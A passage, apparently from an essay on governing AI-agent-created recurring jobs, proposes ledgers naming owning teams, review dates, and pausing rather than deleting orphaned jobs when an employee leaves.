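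This example is invented, but each step is ordinary. Pan argues that asking for an end date at the start won't help much, because people who request a recurring job expect it to stay useful and will say to leave it running. The scheduler can set a review date itself instead of relying on their answer. Pan also points out that someone who builds a job by hand learns where it is, while someone who asks an agent for it may remember only that the agent confirmed it.

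At a company, the ledger should name a team as well as a person for each job. When the company closes someone's account, a program can look up that person's entries and send the team each job's purpose, cost and removal instructions. If a non-owner requested the job, as with Ash's scripts, the agent's owner should be responsible for it.

The Kubernetes rule of deleting everything that belonged to a deleted owner would be dangerous here, because the person who left may have set up the backups. It would be safer to give the team two weeks to adopt or end each job, then pause any job the team has done neither with and keep its files. Backups and security monitors should keep running until someone decides what to do with them. An expensive job may need a shorter deadline, since two more weeks of the $14.40-a-day prompt would cost about $200.
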